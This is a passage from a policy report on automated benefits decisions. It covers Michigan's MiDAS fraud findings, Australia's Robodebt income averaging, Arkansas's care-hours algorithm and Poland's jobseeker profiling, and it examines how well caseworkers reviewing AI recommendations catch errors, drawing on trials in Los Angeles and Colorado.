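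The error rate most often cited for MiDAS is 93%. It comes from the state's first review, in 2016, of cases that the software had decided alone, in which reviewers overturned 20,965 of 22,427 (Associated Press, 2017). Gilman repeats the figure, and so does *Automated Stategraft*, a 2024 case study by Kohl, a law professor who had represented some of the accused. Kohl applies it to all of the 60,000 or more fraud findings, but the complete review supports a lower figure.

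| Group of cases | Reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by software alone, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, progress by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Decided by software alone, final count (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final count (August 2017) | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases without an appeal, final count | 62,784 | 70% |

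The two percentages for software-only decisions cover different sets of cases. If the final count of 40,195 includes all 22,427 cases from the first review, reviewers reversed about 74% of the other 17,768, which lowered the overall rate to 85%. The agency's announcement does not explain why the group grew. The agency may have reclassified some cases, since it had earlier counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement and finished with 22,589.

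In most reversals, the agency concluded that it had overpaid the claimant but that the claimant had not meant to deceive it. The fraud finding and the penalty were wrong, but the claimant may still have owed some repayment. The 70% is therefore not the share of people who had been fully entitled to what they received.

### Did staff involvement help?

In the final count, the error rate was 85% without human involvement and 44% with it. Human involvement may have reduced errors, but there are several reasons not to treat the difference as a measurement of its effect.

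Cases were not assigned to staff at random, so those that went to an investigator may have been stronger or weaker to begin with. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes them as cases in which there had been contact with the claimant. Claimants who had responded were also less likely to receive an automatic fraud finding for not responding. Reviewers later overturned, as a matter of policy, every finding based only on a failure to respond, which raised the reversal rate most among cases the software had decided without staff.

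It is also unclear what "staff involvement" meant. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, staff who made fraud determinations used the same decision trees as the software. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed in questionnaire answers that he had written by hand two years earlier. According to the log, the software moved his cases from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" about four hours later, yet a staff member swore that she had decided them. The agency once estimated that only about 14.8% of fraud findings from the period might have been fully automatic, but its final count works out to roughly 60%.

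The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports on the first 14,454 cases with staff involvement, of which reviewers overturned 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged quarterly wages. The Department of Labor had since ruled out that method, so reviewers reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often slow to do. Some of those claimants may really have worked while claiming. The staff who first handled the cases had generally not caught the faulty method and had let the averaged wages stand. Reversals for all other reasons made up about 13% of the cases reviewed.

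### Michigan's remedies

Michigan's legislature changed the law at the end of 2016 with a bill that became Public Act 522 (MichiganVotes, *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522*). The bill bars the unemployment agency from finding fraud solely because a computer has spotted a discrepancy. Under the version the House passed, the agency must examine the facts and decide independently that the person acted on purpose, and it must have weekly wage figures from the employer before it can establish fraud over unreported earnings (Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency, *Unemp. Benefit Reduction; Penalties*, 2016). The Senate Fiscal Agency warned that human oversight could mean fewer fraud cases and less money for the penalty fund. Kohl notes that the legislature later cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100% of the overpayment.

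The requirement to decide independently matters because a promise of human review had not convinced everyone. In May 2016, nine months after the switch-off, the state said a person was reviewing every automatic fraud flag. John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, a legal group that was suing the agency, told Michigan Public (2016) that the state was still deciding fraud cases automatically.

Under a federal settlement in early 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to send fraud notices by post as well as email and to hold off collecting while an appeal was pending (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). The agency's review led to refunds of $20.8 million. A separate class action, begun in 2015, did not end until January 2024, when a court approved $20 million for about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan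 Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). To qualify, claimants needed an automatic fraud finding and a first collection on or after March 9, 2015, which excluded people whose wages the agency had begun to take before then (State of Michigan, 2023).

In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (FindLaw) that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from the remaining claims. The four remaining plaintiffs had received questionnaires and notices before the agency took any money. They could also have asked the agency to reconsider, then appealed to an administrative judge, asked that judge for a rehearing, and appealed to a commission and then a state court. The court held that no existing law clearly forbade the notices, but it did not decide whether they were constitutional. Michigan formally offered these five levels of review during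 a period in which claimants let more than nine in ten fraud findings stand.

### Australia: a year's pay divided by 26

Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, had for years compared the earnings that recipients reported with tax records. Staff would usually ask the employer for details before raising a debt. Under a scheme that critics named Robodebt, which the government introduced in 2015 and largely automated in 2016, recipients had to explain the difference instead. If they did not, the software could take their earnings for the year from the tax record and spread them evenly, typically over 26 fortnights.

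Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, and that is where the false debts came from. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (These figures are invented to keep the sums simple.) A cook has no work for 13 fortnights, reports this correctly and draws $500 each time. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that level of earnings the benefit would be:

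$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

The software therefore calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work, and it bills her for $5,850, although she owes nothing. The calculation would have been right if she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year. Averaging fails for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to move on and off benefits.

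Recipients got a letter asking them to account for the difference, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Charette reported in 2018 that more than 20% of the notices were mistaken or demanded far more than the person owed. The government said the system was working as intended and refused a parliamentary committee's call to suspend it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, examined the small share of debts that reached a tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt, and he ruled the same way in several more cases that year. The tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings, so other recipients could not find or cite them. The department did not appeal to the higher level, whose decisions were public. It accepted the result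 for each claimant and went on averaging everyone else's income. Colleagues in the Department of Social Services had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging income this way was unlawful.

Appeals reversed the debts of the people who won, but the software kept issuing the same kind of debt. The commission recommended that the government set up a way to identify tribunal decisions that raise a significant point of law, bring them to senior lawyers in the departments, and publish them.

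In November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government conceded in a Federal Court case that one woman's debt had no lawful basis, and it stopped raising debts on averaged income alone. In 2020 it promised to refund about A$721 million on 470,000 debts. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

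### Arkansas: hours of care that nobody could explain

In Michigan and Australia, a claimant who understood the rule could show why it was wrong, but in Arkansas claimants could not tell what the rule was. The state's Medicaid programme pays for aides who help disabled and older people at home with washing, dressing and eating. Until 2016 a nurse assessed each person and used her own judgement to set the weekly hours, up to a limit. After that, the nurse filled in a long questionnaire, and an algorithm used some of the answers to sort the person into a group with a fixed allowance of hours. The nurse could no longer add time for someone who plainly needed it.

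People whose condition had not changed were told they would get fewer hours of care. Kevin De Liban, the legal aid lawyer who sued the state and later co-wrote *Rethinking the Loop*, told Axios that thousands of residents lost care this way and that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be. For more than a year and a half after the switch, the state had nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked, so he worked it out himself. De Liban was the state's opponent, but the litigation also revealed errors that did not depend on his interpretation. The software mishandled cerebral palsy and diabetes, which left some people with fewer hours than the algorithm was designed to give them.

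An individual hearing is poorly suited to finding a fault like that. A recipient can show that a nurse ticked the wrong box, but to show that a correctly ticked box has the wrong effect, she needs somebody to tell her what effect it has, and the official at the hearing did not know either. Recipients got an answer only when a small group of them had lawyers with the time to reconstruct the calculation. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order against the algorithm in 2017. In 2018 a state judge barred it because the department had adopted it without giving the public proper notice. That ground was procedural, so the court did not have to decide how many hours of care anyone needed.

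### What the three systems had in common

Each government replaced a person's inquiry with an assumption. Michigan's software treated a claimant's failure to respond as proof of intent to defraud. Australia's treated average income as proof of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. Arkansas used the group a person was assigned to instead of a nurse's judgment of that person's needs. The assumptions were correct for some claimants, and the agencies left the others to prove that they were exceptions.

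The errors also tended to save the agency money, at least until it had to pay refunds, so it had less reason to look for them than for overpayments, which claimants have no reason to appeal. The people with a reason to complain were mostly poor, ill or no longer in touch with the agency. The officials who decided appeals had no authority over the software, and those who did could treat each defeat as a single unlucky case.

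These three cases show how long a bad rule can stay in place when decisions are reviewed only on appeal. But all three are notorious failures, and an agency that had tested its rules properly would not appear in this history, so they are not evidence of how often automatic decisions go wrong.

### "These were bad rules, not AI"

It is fair to object to using these cases in an argument about AI, because none of the systems resembled the language models that agencies are buying in 2026. MiDAS followed decision trees that people had written, Robodebt did a division calculation, and the Arkansas algorithm assigned people to groups by a fixed procedure. According to Kohl, MiDAS's vendor said the system was working as the state had intended. A better model might even have helped, for instance by reading the payslips that would have shown which weeks somebody had worked.

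The objection is right about the cause of the errors. These histories are weak evidence of how accurate a modern AI system would be, and MiDAS's 93% is not an error rate for AI. They are better evidence about appeals, because a claimant faces the same steps whatever kind of software made the decision.

Errors caused by fixed rules were easier to trace and correct than a language model's may be. Once lawyers had found the averaging step, they could describe it in a sentence, a regulator could forbid it, and reviewers could identify the files it had affected. Reviewers in Michigan could reverse every finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire without arguing about each one. A language model might make fewer mistakes overall, but it may misread the packer's account of how her job ended, read the next claimant's correctly, and then misread a third for a different reason. If only 7% of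 claimants appealed, each tribunal would see isolated errors, and there might be no common rule for a lawyer to find.

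## Co-pilot review: how an AI recommendation becomes a caseworker's decision

Under co-pilot review, a caseworker might catch a language model's scattered mistakes even when the claimant never appeals. Whether she does depends largely on what the tool shows her and how hard it is for her to disagree.

### Four kinds of help

An AI assistant can find documents or rules, summarise a file, draft questions and letters, or recommend an outcome. Any of these can determine the result of a case, although only a recommendation looks like a decision.

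A search tool affects what the caseworker reads. Suppose the laid-off packer uploads nine files, and one is a screenshot of her supervisor's message telling her to go home. If the tool brings up the warehouse's statement and her application form but not the screenshot, her account appears unsupported. The caseworker can check the documents the tool shows her, but nothing prompts her to look for any it missed.

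A summary rewords the facts in a file, and its wording can imply a conclusion even when it seems neutral. For the same file, "left mid-shift after a dispute" suggests that a packer quit, while "sent home mid-shift after a dispute" suggests that she did not.

The questions the tool drafts affect later evidence. If it writes "Why did you resign?", the packer has to explain something she denies doing, and a muddled answer may count against her. Drafted letters come at the end, when sending a finished refusal is easier than rewriting it.

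A recommendation is the easiest kind of help to monitor because it states an answer that the agency can compare with the caseworker's determination. The other kinds leave no such record; for example, a caseworker who never saw the screenshot has not overridden anything. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the EU's AI law, warns that people may rely too heavily on a system meant only to support their decision, and that it is unclear how anyone could prove that a system had not influenced them.

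### One screen, and the price of disagreeing

A caseworker deciding why the packer's job ended might see a coloured box at the top of the screen that reads "Deny. Voluntary quit. Confidence 88%." Below it are a four-line summary and a link to the warehouse's statement. The packer's statement and uploads are under a second tab. At the bottom, an "Accept" button closes the file and fills in the notice, while a "Change" button opens a form for a reason code, a written justification and a supervisor's approval.

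The caseworker sees the recommendation before the evidence, so she may read the warehouse's statement as confirmation, when it is only one of two conflicting accounts. The 88% may be only the model's score for its own output, never checked against the results of past cases, but it looks like the chance that the packer quit. The evidence for the other side is in another tab, which she has no particular reason to open.

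A caseworker's workload can also affect whether she accepts a recommendation. Suppose she has 40 files to finish in seven hours, a little over 10 minutes each. If accepting a recommendation takes two minutes and changing it takes 25, each change uses up the time for more than two files. She might still change a result when she is sure it is wrong, but she has a reason to accept a doubtful one.

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 2,784 people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort.

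Ordinary quality control can also make it harder for caseworkers to depart from a recommendation. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a rules engine that caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city use to assess eligibility for welfare. Legal experts check that the software follows the law. Caseworkers make the final determination, a point the city's public register of algorithms emphasises. At a workshop, a legal adviser from a civil society organisation objected that the register cannot show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. The adviser suggested that they might be short of time, and might have to justify any departure from Avola's recommendation in a report that quality-assurance staff would then check.

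Nobody measured whether this discourages Avola's users from disagreeing. The study's eight participants were city officials, ombudsman staff and campaigners, not caseworkers, and de Troya and colleagues describe the problem in a hypothetical scenario. In it, an out-of-date record leads Avola to the wrong result, the caseworker trusts the tool because it "implements the law", and an eligible person loses a benefit. The city would have trouble noticing such errors because its impact assessment did not track them, describing them as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

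Requiring caseworkers to give reasons when they change an AI recommendation protects claimants from careless or prejudiced changes, and a second reader may catch some of them. But if quality staff read only the files with changes, a caseworker can get into trouble for wrongly changing a recommendation but never for wrongly accepting one. An agency could remove that difference by asking for a brief reason in either case and checking some of both, although this would take extra time on every file.

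### When review reduces errors

A caseworker can remove the system's errors and can also add new ones. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the system is wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the caseworker catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. The error rate after review is:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the errors she misses, and the second is the errors she makes.

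Suppose 10,000 claimants are all eligible and a system wrongly recommends denying 5% of them. Without review, 500 people are wrongly denied. If caseworkers catch 30% of these errors and wrongly change 2% of the correct recommendations, they prevent 150 wrongful denials but cause 190 among the 9,500 people the system would have approved. The total rises to 540.

Review helps only if the caseworkers correct more errors than they introduce, which requires *f* to be less than *ed*/(1 − *e*). Here the break-even point is 0.015/0.95, or about 1.6%, and the caseworkers are slightly above it at 2%.

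The break-even point depends on the system's error rate. The next table varies only that rate, for the same caseworkers (*d* = 30%, *f* = 2%).

| System's error rate | Wrongful denials without review | Wrongful denials after review | Break-even *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,560 | 7.5% |
| 5% | 500 | 540 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 268 | 0.3% |

Caseworkers who remove hundreds of errors from a poor system's recommendations would more than double the errors in a very good system's, because nearly all of those are already right. Real caseworkers would probably change fewer results once they learned that the system was reliable. That would lower *f*, but probably also *d*, since someone who has seen a hundred correct recommendations in a row has less reason to read the next file closely.

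The formula compares review with the system working alone, but an agency that has always relied on caseworkers may care more about how review compares with caseworkers working without AI. If its staff wrongly deny 8% of eligible people without AI, then 5.4% with review is an improvement, even though the system alone would reach 5%. Both comparisons leave out ineligible applicants, for whom the mistake is a wrongful approval. They need a separate calculation with their own values of *d* and *f*, and the agency has to decide how many wrongful approvals it would accept to prevent one wrongful denial.

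### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias would make *d* small, because a caseworker who tends to follow the system will miss errors she could have caught. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether an offender would reoffend. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, as they did in all four studies that found none. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier experiments may come from participants who had no incentive to check.

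This is moderately good news for benefits agencies, because caseworkers know the rules and do this work for a living. But a caseworker with 40 files to finish has some of the same reasons to hurry as an online worker paid by the task.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias, the tendency to defer to advice because it comes from a machine, and selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it matches one's existing beliefs about a group. In the first experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's, and a second experiment gave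 the same result.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Participants in both experiments were members of the public. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. They suspect that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm.

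The null result on automation bias shows only that the label "algorithm" did not attract more trust than the label "expert". People may still follow wrong advice from either source, and a claimant loses just as much from a wrong decision if her caseworker trusts the software no more than an experienced colleague. A one-off decision in an experiment also cannot show how people respond to a tool they have used for months.

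*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their own intuition. This pattern is close to selective adherence, though the study concerned the officers' professional judgement and not their beliefs about a group. It gives some hope that experienced staff will reject faulty advice, but it also means that a fair system may do little to correct a biased official, which fits the European experiments with hiring and lending professionals.

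In the formula, selective adherence means that *d* differs between groups. Suppose an agency handles 5,000 eligible claimants from each of two groups, and its system wrongly recommends denying 250 people in each. If caseworkers catch 40% of the errors in one group and 10% in the other, 150 wrongful denials remain in the first and 225 in the second. An audit of the software alone would show the same error rate for both groups.

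### Poland: fewer than one change in 100

Poland's system for sorting jobseekers provides a figure for how often staff disagree with a computer. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, reports in *Poland* that the system used 24 pieces of information about each person. Eight came from registration and the rest from an interview at a computer. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to match each reply to a fixed list, which had 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work.

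About two thirds of people went into the second of the three categories, called profiles, and could get the widest range of help. Around 30% went into the third, which was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. In practice, job centres had little to offer them. According to early statistics, clerks changed just under 1 in 100 results.

The clerk was also the only check on the system. Jobseekers had no right to learn how it had reached its result, to challenge that result or to demand that a person intervene. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by the Warsaw sociologists Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zieleńska, concludes that profiling shut many unemployed people out of support programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal.

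AlgorithmWatch attributes the low figure to lack of time, as the EDPS does, and to clerks' fear of trouble with their supervisors. Satisfaction with the tool does not seem to explain it, since 44% of local job centres said in the government's evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska studied this puzzle using interviews, documents and statistics. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), they report that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, partly because of government policy and the way offices were run. Some staff also worked around the tool without openly correcting it. In *How Context Matters* (2025), Sztandar-Sztanderska later sorted the influences on such oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Retraining clerks to resist automation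 bias would therefore have dealt with only part of the problem.

Practice also varied by office. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer effectively decided in many areas, while in others its result was one part of a wider assessment. After criticism from auditors and a 2018 Constitutional Court ruling, the government agreed to abolish the system by December 2019. The court objected that parliament had not set out in law which data the tool could use, so it did not have to decide whether clerks exercised real control.

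### What a low override rate can prove

The override rate, *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*, counts both good and bad changes. The caseworkers in the earlier example made 150 right changes and 190 wrong ones in 10,000 cases, an override rate of 3.4%. A second team that caught 340 of the 500 errors and never changed a correct result would have the same rate, but would leave 160 wrongful denials instead of 540.

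A low override rate becomes informative once the agency has an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong. Reviewers cannot fix more cases than they change, so the final error rate is at least the system's error rate minus the override rate. If the Polish tool had put 10% of jobseekers in the wrong profile and clerks had changed 1% of results, at least 9% of jobseekers would still have had the wrong profile.

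The tool probably made many errors, so it is hard to believe that 99% of the profiles were right. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the tool failed basic standards of method. The data about jobseekers were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied the statistical model and fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of the results.

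The recorded rate may also miss some human influence. A clerk who knew which profile the usual answer would produce could choose a different one of the 22 answers. The statistics would then show that she agreed with the computer's result, even though she had influenced it. This workaround may help the jobseeker, but it also hides the fault from anyone who could repair the tool.

When a reviewer and the software use the same method, their agreement does not prove that a decision is accurate. Michigan's fraud staff, for example, shared the software's method when they let averaged wages stand. A high override rate is also ambiguous, because the system may be bad or staff may distrust a good one.

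### Judging first and showing the evidence

Designers have proposed several changes to the screen that might help caseworkers catch more errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes research on the causes of automation bias and its remedies as still uncertain, and most of the evidence comes from outside benefits work.

One proposal is to hide the recommendation until the caseworker has recorded her own provisional finding. She then has to read the packer's file before she sees "Deny", and the agency gets a record of every case in which the AI changed her mind. But she does nearly all the work she would have done without the AI, so the agency loses most of the time it hoped to save. If she is in a hurry, she may also enter a guess just to see the recommendation. And if she bases her finding on an AI summary, she has not judged the case independently.

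A medical study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), used this order with 46 physicians, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

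Answering first did not fully protect the physicians from the AI's errors. In 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer. All the physicians answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the study cannot show whether they would have done worse if they had seen it at the start. Some of the improvement may also have come from looking at the question twice.

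Another proposal is to put the evidence itself on the screen. Seeing the two statements side by side would help the packer's caseworker, but somebody still has to choose what to show, and an AI tool that has already produced an answer may select passages that support it. Chanda and colleagues guarded against this in a way that agencies could copy. They used a model that highlighted the sentences relevant to the question without access to the system's answer. In the packer's case, a similar tool would highlight whatever bears on how the job ended, including the supervisor's message.

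### Explanations and citations

Explaining the AI's recommendations is a popular remedy, but it has a poor record. The Dutch police officers did not trust recommendations more when the system explained them. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which explanations increased people's reliance on AI without improving their decisions. They also cite a study in which coloured overlays on scans made radiologists defer faster to the AI's diagnoses, whether those were right or wrong.

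It probably matters whether the caseworker can check the explanation. A rules engine can show that it compared a monthly income of $2,310 with a limit of $2,215, and she can check both numbers and the rule. A language model's explanation for its conclusion that the packer quit is only more text from the same model.

Citations look more promising because they point to something outside the model. In the physician study, the AI was right on 93% of questions for which most raters thought a cited passage supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. But physicians who saw support in a cited passage were more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

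| Situation | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong, AI was right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician was right, AI was wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The figures on wrong advice are less reliable than the large gap suggests, because they rest on 48 decisions and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have judged a citation supportive because they had already accepted the answer. The study also used exam-style questions about skin disease, so trials of AI assistants in Los Angeles and Colorado are closer to benefits casework.

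Even so, the same mistake could easily happen in a benefits office. Suppose the AI recommends denying the packer's claim and cites the state's rule on people who quit without good cause. The rule is real and relevant, but it does not show that the packer quit, which is the only point in dispute. A caseworker who clicks the link and finds a real law may still feel that she has checked the recommendation.

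Chanda and colleagues suggest testing designs that warn when a search has found little, show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same topic, and require an explicit check before people revise their own answer. The last idea would reverse the arrangement on the packer's screen, because the caseworker would have to do extra work to replace her own view with the machine's. It could backfire, because the physicians corrected nearly five answers for every one they changed from right to wrong, so a check that discouraged both kinds of change equally would have left them less accurate.

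## What trials of AI assistants for caseworkers found

Whether co-pilot review improves on the software alone depends on how often caseworkers catch its errors and how often they reject its correct advice. Researchers have studied this in a few randomised trials, which assign the tool to caseworkers or cases by chance. Two trials, in Los Angeles and Colorado, concern benefits. A larger one concerns child protection, but its researchers used hospital records to track the outcomes of real decisions.

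### Los Angeles: a chatbot with a chosen error rate

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations between May and July 2025. They help people apply for many different programmes but do not decide eligibility. Their mistakes still matter, because someone wrongly told she does not qualify may never apply, and would then have no decision to appeal.

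Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about CalFresh. The researchers drafted the questions with a language model, starting from mistakes that SNAP auditors often find, and at least two auditors confirmed each answer. In one question, caseworkers had to decide whether a client may deduct travel costs for a medical appointment, which depends on whether the client is elderly or disabled.

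The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to see only the questions and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside each one. The suggestions came from real language models, but the researchers picked them in advance and controlled how many of the 45 were wrong, from 0 to 21, so the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%. Because the researchers set the accuracy, the results will stay useful as models improve.

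| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Chatbot's average score | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | – | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 98% | 76% |

In each of the three bands, caseworkers with a chatbot scored higher than those without one but lower than the chatbot itself. Accepting every suggestion from the best chatbots would have given a score of 98%, but the caseworkers who saw them averaged 76%. Gosciak and colleagues call this gap the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers' scores rose with the chatbot's accuracy until it reached about 80%, then levelled off. Even when every suggestion was right, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, compared with 22% without help.

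Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. For 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, some a right one and some none. Without a suggestion, 38% of answers were correct. A right suggestion raised that to 73%, and a wrong one cut it to about 19%. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to 30%, though only four of the 35 questions were easy. In the co-pilot formula, *d* was about 19% and *f* about 27%. At those values, the caseworkers would have improved on the chatbot's own answers only if it had been wrong well over half the time.

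The caseworkers' ratings of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They said they followed about 70% of its suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly with its quality. This helps explain the plateau, since people who reject a similar share of suggestions from any chatbot will reject more correct ones as the chatbot improves. Years of experience made little difference to the caseworkers' scores. The median question took about as long with a suggestion (37 seconds) as without one (38 seconds).

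Gosciak and colleagues conclude that people ignoring correct advice is a much larger problem than people following wrong advice, given how chatbots are likely to improve. The test scores support this, but caseworkers had some reason to be cautious. The suggestions had no citations, and the researchers had asked participants not to look anything up, so participants could not check them. The real chatbot that inspired the study got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right and 76% of a set with free-text answers. A caseworker who accepted everything from that chatbot would do better on average, but would pass on a wrong answer between one time in seven and one time in four.

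The ban on looking things up also means that 49% probably understates how well these caseworkers do with a policy manual open. The test was meant to be difficult, and participants said only about half the questions resembled situations they encountered at work. The researchers also chose the most helpful correct suggestions and the most plausible incorrect ones, which may have made the effects of both larger than they would be in an office. About 37% of participants failed an attention check, but excluding them did not change the direction of the results.

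### Fourteen weeks with the chatbot at work

Nava, the company that built the real chatbot, also tried it in ordinary casework. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, describe a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Unlike the suggestions in the trial, this chatbot's answers cited the policy documents they came from. About 65% of the caseworkers used it, sending an average of 14 questions each, or roughly one a week. Use fell during the pilot and varied widely between sites. The heaviest users worked at sites where managers kept encouraging them and staff took an active part in training.

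Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives some reasons why caseworkers stopped using the chatbot. Some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot that it existed. Others felt they already knew the answer, or found it quicker to hand over a phone number. The chatbot couldn't list nearby shelters, and its answers had no date, so people worried about passing on old rules.

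In the trial, a correct suggestion raised accuracy on easy questions only from 75% to 85%, so a caseworker who asks the chatbot only about hard cases may lose little accuracy. But she has to recognise which cases are hard, and a caseworker who is confidently wrong about a medical deduction has no reason to open the chatbot.

Chen and colleagues summarise the accuracy gain as 40%. This appears to be a relative figure, because average accuracy in the trial rose 21 percentage points, from 49% to 70%. It also doesn't measure the effect of the chatbot in the pilot, because about two thirds of the trial participants who saw suggestions saw them from a chatbot more accurate than Nava's own. The pilot was inconclusive on whether the chatbot made the work less of a strain, partly because few people answered the final survey.

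### Colorado: better drafts than the old ones, but no gain from the tool

The staff in the Colorado trial, adjudicators at the state's unemployment agency, do decide eligibility. The tool helped with one part of their job, writing follow-up questions when a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended. If the packer had claimed in Colorado, an adjudicator might have had to ask her what her supervisor said and ask the warehouse whether it had warned her.

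The tool's first language model reads the claim and suggests topics to ask about. The adjudicator picks some of them or adds her own, and a second model drafts the questions, which she can edit, delete or add to. Magesh and colleagues used small models that could run on the agency's own computer system, because claimants' records were not allowed to leave it. They trained the drafting model on 46,000 examples from the work of adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced, after using a larger model to tidy the wording.

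The agency chose eight adjudicators to take part. The researchers drew 200 old claims in which the worker had apparently quit, and gave each claim to four of the eight, two with the tool and two without. Each adjudicator worked on 10 claims a week, alternating between weeks with and without the tool. This produced 788 drafts. Six senior and quality-assurance staff then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one they would rather send.

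The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adjudicators with the tool asked slightly more questions (4.3 instead of 3.8) but were no more likely to contact somebody. All eight still called it useful and six said they would use it regularly, although only four thought it saved them time. They said that in simple cases it quickly confirmed that there was little to ask, but in complicated ones editing its drafts took up the time it had saved.

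The quality results look contradictory until the comparisons are set side by side.

| Drafts compared | Reviewers' preference | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, and the questions the agency originally sent | Model 54%, original 31% | 90 |
| Adjudicators without the tool, and the original questions | Adjudicators 56%, original 26% | 105 |
| Adjudicators with the tool, and adjudicators without it | No clear preference | 750 |
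| Adjudicators with the tool, and model alone | Adjudicators, by a clear margin | 202 |

The model beat the original questions, and so did the adjudicators who worked without it. Magesh and colleagues offer three reasons why people in the trial did better than the staff who first handled the claims. They may have been more expert. They had no backlog, and the trial software put all the relevant material on one screen. They may also have taken more care because they knew they were being studied (a Hawthorne effect). The trial cannot separate these explanations, but any of them would raise the standard the tool had to beat. Because the model had learned to imitate good adjudicators, it is not surprising that it improved on ordinary, hurried work but added little to careful work by experienced people.

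Agencies that test a tool by comparing new files with last year's may credit the AI with improvement it didn't cause. In Colorado, that comparison would have shown a clear improvement, but adjudicators without the AI also improved.

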